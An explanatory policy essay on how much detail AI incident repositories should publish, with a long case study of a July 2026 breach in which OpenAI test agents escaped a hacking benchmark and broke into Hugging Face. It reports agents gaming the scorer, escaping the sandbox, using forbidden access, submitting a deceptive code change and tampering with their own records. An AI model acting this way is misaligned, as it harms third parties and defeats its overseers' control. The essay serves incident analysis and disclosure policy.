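# Withholding hazardous details from public AI incident repositories

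## What an incident repository publishes and which details can aid misuse

A public AI incident repository lets anyone read records of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Each record covers one event and has fields such as the date, the system's developer, the people harmed and the cause. Most records are safe to publish, such as one about a lawyer filing a brief with invented citations or a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. A few describe an attack in enough detail for a reader to repeat it, so a government that collects such reports has to decide how much of the description to publish.

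Two of the best-known public repositories are the AI Incident Database, which a US nonprofit maintains, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also had 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm.

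These collections exist mainly so that people can learn from failures. The AI Incident Database took inspiration from the CVE program, the public list of known software flaws, and aims to make similar incidents less likely to recur, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Researchers use it to study patterns of harm, and its site also lists product developers and public relations managers as users. A separate goal is accountability, which means holding someone responsible for harm that has already happened. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few serve both goals, because the goals call for opposite designs. For example, an engineer is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine the company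 for it. The goals also require different fields in a report, since accountability depends mostly on who did what to whom, while learning depends on the cause and the method, which carry most of the risk of misuse.

Public databases work from news stories and other open material. A government clearinghouse, which receives incident reports, assesses them and passes them on in full or in part, can also take confidential reports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, recommends a mix of legally required reports, voluntary reports from organizations, and reports from the public in its *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*. California, for example, already requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to *Open Problems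 in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

Confidential reports can contain much more detail than news stories. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack the browser history and chain of thought of an agent, an AI system that acts by itself, for example by running commands or using websites. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes as it works. Such material would help both investigators and imitators understand how an attack succeeded. A repository that repeats a news story adds little to what an attacker can already find, but a clearinghouse may hold the only written account outside the company.

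### Written rules in the existing repositories

The published standards of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor contain no rule on hazardous details, and the announcements of a third scheme, run by the US nonprofit MITRE, do not show whether it has one.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current standard, dated October 1, 2026. It has detailed rules on dates, titles, tags and duplicate entries, but none on details that could help a reader repeat an attack. Editors write a description of about 500 characters, which leaves little room for an exploit, but they also attach the complete text of every source. They may not paraphrase or summarize that text, because the guide defines their job as preserving evidence. A technical post-mortem with working attack steps would therefore be archived whole, and the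 copy could remain after the original publisher removed the steps. The guide does exclude most proof-of-concept attacks from the incident collection, but on the grounds that they harmed no one. It also has a privacy rule, under which editors should leave out the name of an elderly scam victim in a local news story if the victim's identity adds nothing.

The OECD monitor involves even less human handling. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models pick out the AI incidents, and another model writes a title, summary and harm labels from the top three articles on each event. The OECD has used this process since November 2024, and the steps it lists include no check for hazardous details. That gap is defensible while the monitor draws only on the press,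 but the OECD was also developing an open submission process, and submissions can contain facts that the press has not published.

MITRE started by restricting who receives incident data. Under the scheme that MITRE (2024) launched in October 2024, anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership in a trusted community that receives "protected and anonymized" data. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) promise in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that the data will be "appropriately sanitized and technically focused". Neither announcement defines "sanitized". Christina Liaghati, who led MITRE's work on trustworthy AI, said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) that the practice lets organizations share events without worrying about damage to their reputations. That explains why MITRE removes a company's name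 but not whether it also removes the exploit, and "technically focused" suggests that much of the exploit may stay.

MITRE also publishes case studies in ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 20 new ones from the same project. An earlier case, ShadowRay, shows why defenders want this material. Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many machines, did not check whether the person submitting a job had permission. Colter and colleagues explain that security scans left the problem out because people disputed whether it was a flaw or a feature. Attackers exploited it for seven months, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. A company that relied on its scanner would have had no warning, so a public account that named the product and the missing check was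 useful.

### Hazard, uplift and the other reasons for secrecy

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. His definition is deliberately broad and includes spoiled film endings and corporate embarrassment, so a repository needs a narrower one. A hazardous detail is a part of an incident record that would make a harmful act noticeably easier for a reader.

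How much a detail aids misuse depends on its uplift, which is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from it, beyond what they could already find. A trick for getting past a login page gives almost no uplift if it has been on a hacking forum for a year, but a great deal if only one company's engineers know it. Colter and colleagues told their readers about a public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, but anyone could find that collection with a search. Uplift also depends on the reader, since an expert might work out the attack from a one-line description while a novice might fail even with the full instructions.

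Defenders read incident records too, so a repository cannot decide what to publish only by how much a detail would help attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, the main issues are whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing a software flaw often favors defense because the maker can write a patch and send it to everyone, but that the same cannot be assumed for AI research. AI incidents include both kinds of problem. A flaw in a server program may be fixed within weeks, but a prompt that draws weapon instructions out of a freely downloadable model may never have a fix, because nobody can recall the copies.

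In an Effective Altruism Forum overview of incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues consider it dangerous to share active AI security or misuse threats before they are fixed. They also worry that some incident reports could push AI research further along dangerous paths.

Organizations also keep incidents quiet for reasons unrelated to repeat attacks, such as protecting trade secrets or personal privacy, and the word "sensitive" tends to cover all of them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends anonymization and access controls so that companies can share incidents without exposing "proprietary model information or sensitive operational data". A leaked trade secret benefits competitors, while a privacy breach hurts the people whose messages or medical files appear in the record, even if no one repeats the attack.

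Embarrassing details are harder to handle because they can also lead to lawsuits. McGregor (2026) notes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that safety data is also a product liability, since a record that engineers learn from can become a plaintiff's evidence. A public body has no good reason to hide a failure merely because it makes someone look bad, but it does have a practical reason to protect the people who report failures, who may otherwise stop reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European aviation law, which combines a duty to report with mandatory removal of identifying details. This conceals who reported while allowing the account of what went wrong to remain.

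It helps to distinguish these reasons for withholding details because they stop applying at different times. A software flaw becomes less hazardous as users install the fix, but a patient's privacy still needs protection after that, and an incident can embarrass a company for as long as the company exists.

### An invented record, field by field

The record below is invented. It describes an AI agent that a parcel carrier used to sort invoices. The agent broke into a file server through a zero-day, a software flaw that had no fix at the time.

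| Field | Invented entry | Would it help someone repeat the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An AI agent broke into a company's file server | Hardly |
| Date | March 3 | No |
| Developer | Company A, which built the agent | No |
| Victim | Company B, a parcel carrier | Yes, while its server remains open to attack |
| Harm | The agent copied 40,000 customer files to an outside address | No |
| Type of cause | The server skipped a permission check, and the agent had more network access than its task needed | A little |
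| Exact method | The request that gets past the check, and each step that followed | Yes, until most users have a fix |
| Raw logs | Every command, every reply and the agent's written reasoning | Yes |

Bostrom's categories help with the borderline rows. The exact method is what he calls a data hazard, because the details themselves enable harm. The type of cause is closer to an idea hazard, because a skilled reader can use it to work out where to look, though how easily depends on the wording. "A permission failure in server software" is too general to be of much use, but if the entry also names the product and the function at fault, an expert might need only an afternoon to work out the method. Even disclosing that an incident happened can draw attention to a neglected kind of attack, but that is a weak reason to hide the event, particularly from the 40,000 customers.

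Company A would most like to remove the developer's name, but removing it would do nothing to stop a copycat. Publishing the victim's name embarrasses Company B and, until the server is fixed, also helps attackers find a vulnerable target.

Raw logs raise all of these issues at once. They contain the method, customers' data and perhaps Company A's confidential instructions to its agent. They also contain indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other companies check whether the same thing happened to them, such as the outside address that received the files in this case. An editor can publish that address in a warning and withhold the rest of the log. Ezell and colleagues envision a related division for agent incidents, in which the report includes some information and developers keep other information to give investigators on request.

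*Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes that standardized reports use broad categories instead of narrative text. The format is meant to protect privacy, but it would also remove most exploits. It would remove much of what an engineer could learn too, a trade-off the paper acknowledges. People who write real incident reports face the same choice, and the reports on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, left details out.

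### Ways to hold a detail back

Redaction means removing parts of a document and publishing the rest. In the invented record, an editor could cut the exact method and the logs and leave the other six fields almost intact.

Delayed publication withholds a detail until a date or an event, such as the release of a fix. Software security researchers have long used such deadlines.

Tiered access gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, researchers who need to reproduce the failure, or a court. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was founded with a mandate to share information securely, including information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses in models.

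Classification is a formal government order that restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. It would be a poor fit for the invented record because the engineers who would have to repair the server probably have no clearance.

For tiered access, security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of sharing labels that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. The sender chooses the label:

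- TLP:RED limits the information to the individual recipients.
- TLP:AMBER lets recipients pass it to people who need it within their own organization and among its clients. A stricter version, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The labels rely on trust and have no legal force. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already uses them for AI incidents. According to its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the agency checks, anonymizes and enriches the reports it receives, and may then share them with industry and other parts of government under the protocol. For the invented record, the exact method might go to the server's maker as TLP:RED and the outside address to other companies as TLP:GREEN, with the remaining fields marked TLP:CLEAR.

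### Comparing the costs of publishing and withholding

Suppose a copycat attack would cause $50 million in damage, and publishing the exact method raises the chance of one from 2% to 10%. Publication would then add $4 million in expected harm (8% of $50 million). If defenders would gain $1 million from using the method to test their own systems, the harm exceeds the benefit by $3 million, and the repository should wait until these estimates change enough to favor publication.

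If the added harm falls in proportion to the number of vulnerable systems, then once 95% of systems are patched it is 5% of $4 million, or $0.2 million. That is less than the $1 million benefit, so publishing is better. If the benefit stays at $1 million, the two amounts are equal when 75% of systems are patched. The benefit to defenders would presumably shrink too, since patched systems need less testing, but at 95% it would have to fall below $0.2 million for the harm to exceed it.

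All of these figures are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If publication raised the chance of an attack only from 2% to 3%, the added harm would be $0.5 million and the repository should publish on the first day. If the chance rose to 30%, the added harm would be $14 million, and the repository would have to wait until about 93% of systems had the fix. For a route to a weapon, there may be no fix to install, so the harm would never shrink and the delay would have no clear end date.

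Real inputs would be hard to obtain. Repository staff cannot observe who read a record and then attacked someone, or who would have attacked anyway. Incident counts are a poor guide to probability. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present them as safety rates without knowing how widely people use the systems, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes AI harms as systematically underreported. Patch rates are easier to estimate for a cloud service, which its operator can update centrally, than for software on thousands of private servers.

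The calculation's largest omission is accountability. Customers of Company B may want to sue, a regulator may want to know whether Company A ignored a warning, and voters may want to know whether the regulator ignored one too. These interests are hard to quantify, and a calculation that leaves them out will lean toward secrecy. The omission does less damage if the calculation covers only the exact method and the logs, because the repository can publish the names, the date and the harm immediately. But sometimes the method is itself the evidence of negligence, for instance if it shows that the agent needed only a default password. Outsiders who cannot see the method then have to rely on someone else's account of how bad the failure was, often the developer's. The developer knows the most about how easily the attack could happen again and has the most to gain from a high estimate.

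## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and what its reports left out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, none of which OpenAI had intended. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. Through an oversight, many of them had tasks with no valid solution, so they looked for another way to pass. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents began exchanging messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

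Three companies had different information about the breach, and each made its own choices about what to publish. Hugging Face had the logs of the break-in, OpenAI had the agents' commands and written reasoning, and JFrog, a software company, had the source code of the program whose flaw let the agents out.

### Six weeks of disclosure

Hugging Face published the first report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company told customers that a malicious dataset had exploited two flaws in its data processing, that the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials, and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. It had already fixed both flaws. It did not publish the commands or indicators of compromise that it had extracted from more than 17,000 logged events, and it gave no reason for leaving them out. Hugging Face could not name the AI developer because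 it did not yet know whose model had carried out the attack.

OpenAI did not know either at first, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems on July 19, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. OpenAI realized that the two incidents were the same one only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials.

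On July 21, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. It wrote that they had exploited a zero-day in a "package registry cache proxy", a program that keeps copies of software packages so that machines inside a network can install them without going online. It named neither the product nor its maker. OpenAI did not explicitly say why, but it had reported the flaw to the maker and the two were working on a patch, as is normal in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The breach, the models' developer, the victim and the type of cause were all public that day, so very little else was secret. Only a handful of widely used products fit the description, so a skilled attacker could have started from a short list.

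The companies left the product's name out of their statements for six days, far less than the usual deadlines in software security. JFrog identified the product as its own Artifactory and announced a fix late on July 27, in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the name on July 28. Customers of JFrog's cloud service already had the fix, but those who ran Artifactory on their own servers had to install it themselves.

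*Before the Hugging Face Breach*, an article on the news site it-daily, points out that even after the fix, JFrog did not disclose how many flaws the agents had used, which version OpenAI had been running, or what initial access an attacker would need. The access requirement matters to administrators because a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit is more urgent than one that requires a password.

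Neither company confirmed which entries in the public CVE list matched the attack. One candidate, MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* (2026), credits an OpenAI researcher with finding the flaw and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. An assessment that CISA added to the entry on July 27 lists the exploitation status as "none". Either the agents had used a different flaw or the entry was wrong. An administrator who used that field to decide which update to install first had no way to tell which was true. But attackers could compare the old and new versions of the program to see what JFrog had changed, so the companies' silence after July 27 probably hurt defenders more than attackers.

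OpenAI's July 28 update also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services, which it did not name. Hugging Face likewise did not name the "third-party provider" whose systems the agents had used as a base. The provider's name stayed undisclosed for about a day, until Willison (2026) identified it on July 28 as Modal, a cloud computing company.

OpenAI gave a fuller reconstruction on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference. Wijk and colleagues cite two facts from the talk that were missing from OpenAI's July posts. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The speakers still withheld the name of at least one outside service, which they called "organization 1".

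The longest delay concerned OpenAI's own conduct. In July it had written that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report of August 26 contains a less flattering history:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
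- On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory at administrator level.
- On July 6, OpenAI reported that flaw to JFrog, and on July 7 it resumed the tests. The agents then found a different flaw.

None of the omitted information would help anyone repeat the attack. OpenAI had a fair excuse for leaving it out on July 21, one day after it connected the two incidents, but readers waited six days for the name of a vulnerable product and five weeks for the missed warnings. Even then, OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed by the lack of self-reflection about decision making and safety culture.

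### Commands in one report, prose in the other

Hugging Face published its full post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. It filled 23 pages when a Fortune (2026) reporter printed it, and it includes examples of the commands that the agents ran. A companion page of the same title replays the attack from 17,613 logged actions. On that page, Hugging Face says it removed or generalized live credentials, hostnames and indicators, and showed the techniques as observed.

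That rule suits a company that runs the vulnerable system. Once Hugging Face had fixed the two flaws, the commands that exploited them were of little use against it. Commands from later stages, such as moving from one server to the next, could work on other companies' networks, but they rely on weaknesses that attackers already know well. According to Willison, Hugging Face thought that a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses and that the agents differed in speed.

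OpenAI's prose description of the attack names the components at fault and gives the steps in order, and an expert may need little more than that. It also covers flaws in Artifactory, which many organizations run on their own servers and may not have updated. The description may therefore help an attacker more than Hugging Face's code does, even though prose looks more cautious. An editor who removed only code from incident records would leave these details in.

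Defenders used the published detail. Elastic, a security software company, listed the detection rules its customers could switch on for each stage of Hugging Face's timeline. Elastic had a product to promote, and by its own account the attack path was familiar and its rules already covered such behavior, so its analysis mostly confirmed existing defenses. Still, the timeline gave Elastic more usable detail than the July 16 notice, which had named the two flaws and outlined the later stages in a few sentences, without any commands.

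Safety restrictions also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model it could run on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters. A clearinghouse that received raw logs would need to arrange in advance for a model that can analyze them, since the filters cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

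There is no clear sign that anyone misused the printed commands. Attackers did target Artifactory in September, and Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* linked those attacks to the summer's events by product name. JFrog had patched a critical flaw on August 28, and The Stack dates the first public exploitation to September 1. CISA listed the flaw as a known exploited vulnerability the next day, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Other attackers combined two Artifactory flaws to take control of unpatched servers, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026).

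The Stack points to more direct sources for the attackers' method than OpenAI's technical report: the August patch itself and a working demonstration that someone had posted publicly. The report came out two days before the patch, which looks suspicious, but the patch fixed a later flaw than the ones JFrog had fixed in July. The breach may have drawn attackers' attention to Artifactory in general, though the evidence does not establish even that. The episode does show how little time administrators can have to install a patch. Attackers needed four days, so an administrator who updates servers once a month would have been too late.

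### Missing indicators and the 2025 espionage report

Hugging Face withheld its indicators of compromise, although other possible victims could have searched their own logs for them and a copycat would have gained little from them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew the same criticism in November 2025. It had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, its programming agent, to carry out much of an espionage campaign. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry on a later case, puts the number of targets at about 30. Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators, so companies outside that group could not check whether the same attackers had been in their systems. The report did say that Anthropic had notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities, so some defenders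 may have received indicators privately.

Hugging Face's omission was easier to defend because, by the time of its post-mortem, the attacker was known, the attack was over and OpenAI had promised to notify the owners of other affected services directly. The spies of 2025, by contrast, could open new accounts and continue. Some secrecy can be defended even while attackers are still active, since publishing an address shows them what defenders have noticed and prompts them to change it. That is a reason to send indicators to security teams first, under a label such as TLP:GREEN, and publish them once the attackers have moved on, but not to leave potential victims without them.

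### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behavior. On July 29 it reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

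OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. It said that agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on July 13. The investigators' remit did not include checking the June 26 claim. The dates excluded the May message boards and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also limited the work to seven questions, such as which models had taken part, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal what they did. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern.

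Within those limits, the investigators had considerable access. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw chains of thought. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had cut off access to it, reportedly for its own researchers too.

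Publication was more restricted. The investigators could outline the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred, so in the public version they paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases with curly braces. For the same reason, OpenAI cut some figures on the size of the data, part of one agent's name, and some context on how it had trained and used the unreleased model. These are trade secrets rather than hazardous details. The report does discuss at length how agents tried to tamper with the records of their own work, which is much closer to being hazardous.

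Because excerpts are capped, readers cannot check a paraphrase against the original. The agents wrote in a compressed private jargon, and even the investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. The investigators put angle brackets around the parts they were unsure of.

### The redaction summary statement

According to the "redaction summary statement" on the report's first page, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" beyond the cuts noted in the text.

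The statement protects readers against silent censorship. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on a description, the investigators would have had to disclose that in the statement. Readers would then have known that the report had a serious gap, though not what was in it. The investigators could judge what was important because they had seen what OpenAI removed. A government repository could easily adopt the same kind of statement. It reveals nothing hazardous, and in it three named people vouch that the public version is not misleading.

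The statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the draft, not what the investigators never received, and at first they lacked important material. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" on that last visit. A report written after the first visit could have included the same statement in good faith and still given a worse account of the attack.

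The phrase "our conclusions" also limits the assurance. Those conclusions answer seven questions, so the assurance might not cover a fact about a failed safeguard, even one that matters a great deal to a regulator or to Hugging Face's lawyers. The statement omits the amount of text OpenAI removed and a date for reconsidering the cuts, both of which a full withholding notice would include.

The investigators decide what counts as important, but they depend on OpenAI for their next invitation. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI, and a statement about redactions does not cover those changes.

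The investigation improved the public record. In July, OpenAI had written that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues traced the agents' messages and reasoning, and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they had already found a way to produce the answers. The difference matters to anyone who designs such tests, and it would have been very hard to establish from Hugging Face's logs alone.

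### Objections to the arrangement

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders and praise the investigators for their work. But they object that the company whose model had escaped "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They also doubt that three people could understand so much material in six days. The investigators had to hand most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents.

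In one case the report describes, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent-looking description. The model that summarized the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the episode, it suggested that the problem might have been overstated, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change. The investigators caught this error but expect that others remain.

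They defend the arrangement in the report itself, which appeared before these objections. They argue that companies share such information voluntarily and that a harsh experience could deter the next company from doing so. They also praise OpenAI's openness with data and consider the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes. This is a reasonable case for accepting the terms in July 2026, when the realistic alternative was no outside access, but a weaker one for keeping them. Cotra seems to agree. Jackson and Ford quote her view that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

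### Evidence left on the open internet

A month later, a different group, Alex Forman and seven co-authors, examined the attack without asking OpenAI for anything. The agents had stored fragments of their code in almost a million links on a public link-shortening service, and the links were still online. The group reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from them and published the results on September 25 in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

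The researchers found behavior they describe as previously unknown. Agents had searched Slack, Hugging Face's internal messaging system, and kept taking data after clear warnings that it was sensitive. Some of the material was less new than the researchers suggest, since OpenAI's August report had already described part of the chain of web services the agents used. Hugging Face told the researchers that the code duplicated what it had found in its own investigation. But it had not known about this list of links, which contained Hugging Face's access keys and had been public for more than two months.

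By then the keys no longer worked, because Hugging Face had revoked them in July. The group still removed all credentials and personal data before publishing, along with specific details of Hugging Face's infrastructure. At the company's request, it also removed user names and repository names. It did not name the link-shortening service, and it withheld every file it could not decode, since it could not know what the file contained. The redaction notice lists these categories, so readers of the dataset can tell what kinds of information are missing. The group warned Hugging Face four days before publication and OpenAI one day before.

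## US proposals and federal guidance for a restricted clearinghouse

Companies made most of the decisions about what to withhold from accounts of the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that, as a general rule, when an AI agent breaks out, the company decides how, when and what to report. Several proposals from 2024 and 2025 would give part of that decision to a US government clearinghouse, which would read the full report and pass on parts of it. In the second half of 2026, the federal government began building its own reporting channels but decided little about what the public would see.

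### The path of a report from finder to defender

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI. The reports it proposes cover dual-use capabilities, which are model abilities that seriously threaten security or public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale. A developer may discover such a capability while testing a model, so it can report the capability before any harm occurs.

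The scheme has three roles. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, discover the capability. A coordinator, which Congress would designate within the federal government, receives their reports. Defenders are the agencies and companies that can address the problem.

One of the paper's worked examples is a hacking capability that a developer discovers before releasing a model. To illustrate the stages with an invented version of that case, suppose a developer learns that its new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants and write working attacks that exploit them.

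1. The developer sends the coordinator its test results, including one of the attacks.
2. The coordinator judges the report noteworthy and passes it to a working group of agencies that handles cyber risks.
3. The group's lead agency contacts the makers of the software, and the developer uses its model to help them search for more flaws of the same kind.
4. The makers release fixes and the plants install them.
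5. The public learns what the model can do.

O'Brien and colleagues justify reporting by what each kind of defender can do in response. Governments can assess the impact and secure weak points, AI companies can reduce the immediate risk, and providers of computing power can add security and keep records. This implies a workable test for who needs to know a detail, which is whether they can act on it. In the invented case, the software makers need the working attack. A rival AI developer needs to know only that the capability exists, so it can test its own models. A water plant needs the fix and a reason to install it quickly.

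The coordinator also has to decide which reports are noteworthy. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that NIST, the US standards agency, or an outside body such as the Frontier Model Forum lead work on a common language for sorting reports. Ideally it would resemble Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a decision tree that CISA uses for software flaws. Analysts using the tree consider whether anyone is already exploiting a flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control a successful attack gives, and how much essential services and public welfare depend on the affected system. Their answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from monitoring the flaw to acting at once.

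Some of these questions apply to AI better than others. Asking whether anyone is exploiting a capability is of little use to the coordinator when only the developer has the model. An industry body that helps write the scheme also has a conflict of interest, because each noteworthy report brings more scrutiny to one of its members.

Too many reports could be as much of a problem as too few. Many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which may lead companies to report everything to avoid penalties for failing to report. The paper cites the CyberTipline, the US hotline for child sexual abuse material, as a system with such problems. A coordinator with thousands of trivial reports would take longer to find the one about water plants, which would shorten the defenders' head start.

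The process is meant to give defenders "maximal time to respond" before the capability becomes public. The executive summary puts defenders' response before publication but sets no deadline, and none of the paper's seven recommendations concerns eventual publication or outside review of the coordinator's decisions. "Maximal time" has no obvious end, so a cautious coordinator could keep waiting if, for example, one water plant in fifty never installed the fix. Software security researchers adopted disclosure deadlines partly because software makers had little reason to hurry without them.

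In an even harder example from the paper, someone improves an open-source biology design tool, and the new version gives real help in designing pathogens. The tool is already public, so the coordinator can withhold only the finding that it is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues expect governments to track progress and develop countermeasures gradually, which could take years. During that time, a public warning might alert biologists but also direct a would-be attacker to the tool.

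The proposal relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report on their most powerful models, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to strengthen such requirements.

### Full access for government agencies

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a compulsory incident-reporting system for the most extreme threats. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no such threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a technical user who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. If such a user succeeded,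 the developer would have to report the event, even if it caused no damage.

The report would go to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after the discovery. The agency could coordinate emergency containment. It could look for the cause by running the model extensively, examining some of its inner workings and reading the developer's documents. It could then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

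The agency would therefore know much more than the first report contained, and other developers would learn whatever its orders revealed. An order to block a certain kind of request has to describe those requests, so the agency would have to choose between a vague order that companies might carry out badly and a precise one that would disclose the method to every frontier developer.

Ortega's outline assigns every step either to an AI provider or to the agency. It includes no step for telling the public about the incident or for outside review of what the agency keeps secret. The gap is noticeable because the proposal takes aviation as one of its models. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration publishes the orders that require owners to correct unsafe aircraft.

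The regime would also not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack, because it applies only to models already publicly released, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased one. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle write similar cases for models they use internally.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) propose a voluntary alternative in *Message Incoming*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy organization. They ask Congress to create an AI Incident Reporting Hub that would take reports from companies, researchers, civil society and the public. They would probably place it at NIST, which works with companies on standards but does not regulate them, and they estimate it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. People who report incidents could identify themselves to the hub's staff and stay anonymous to everyone else.

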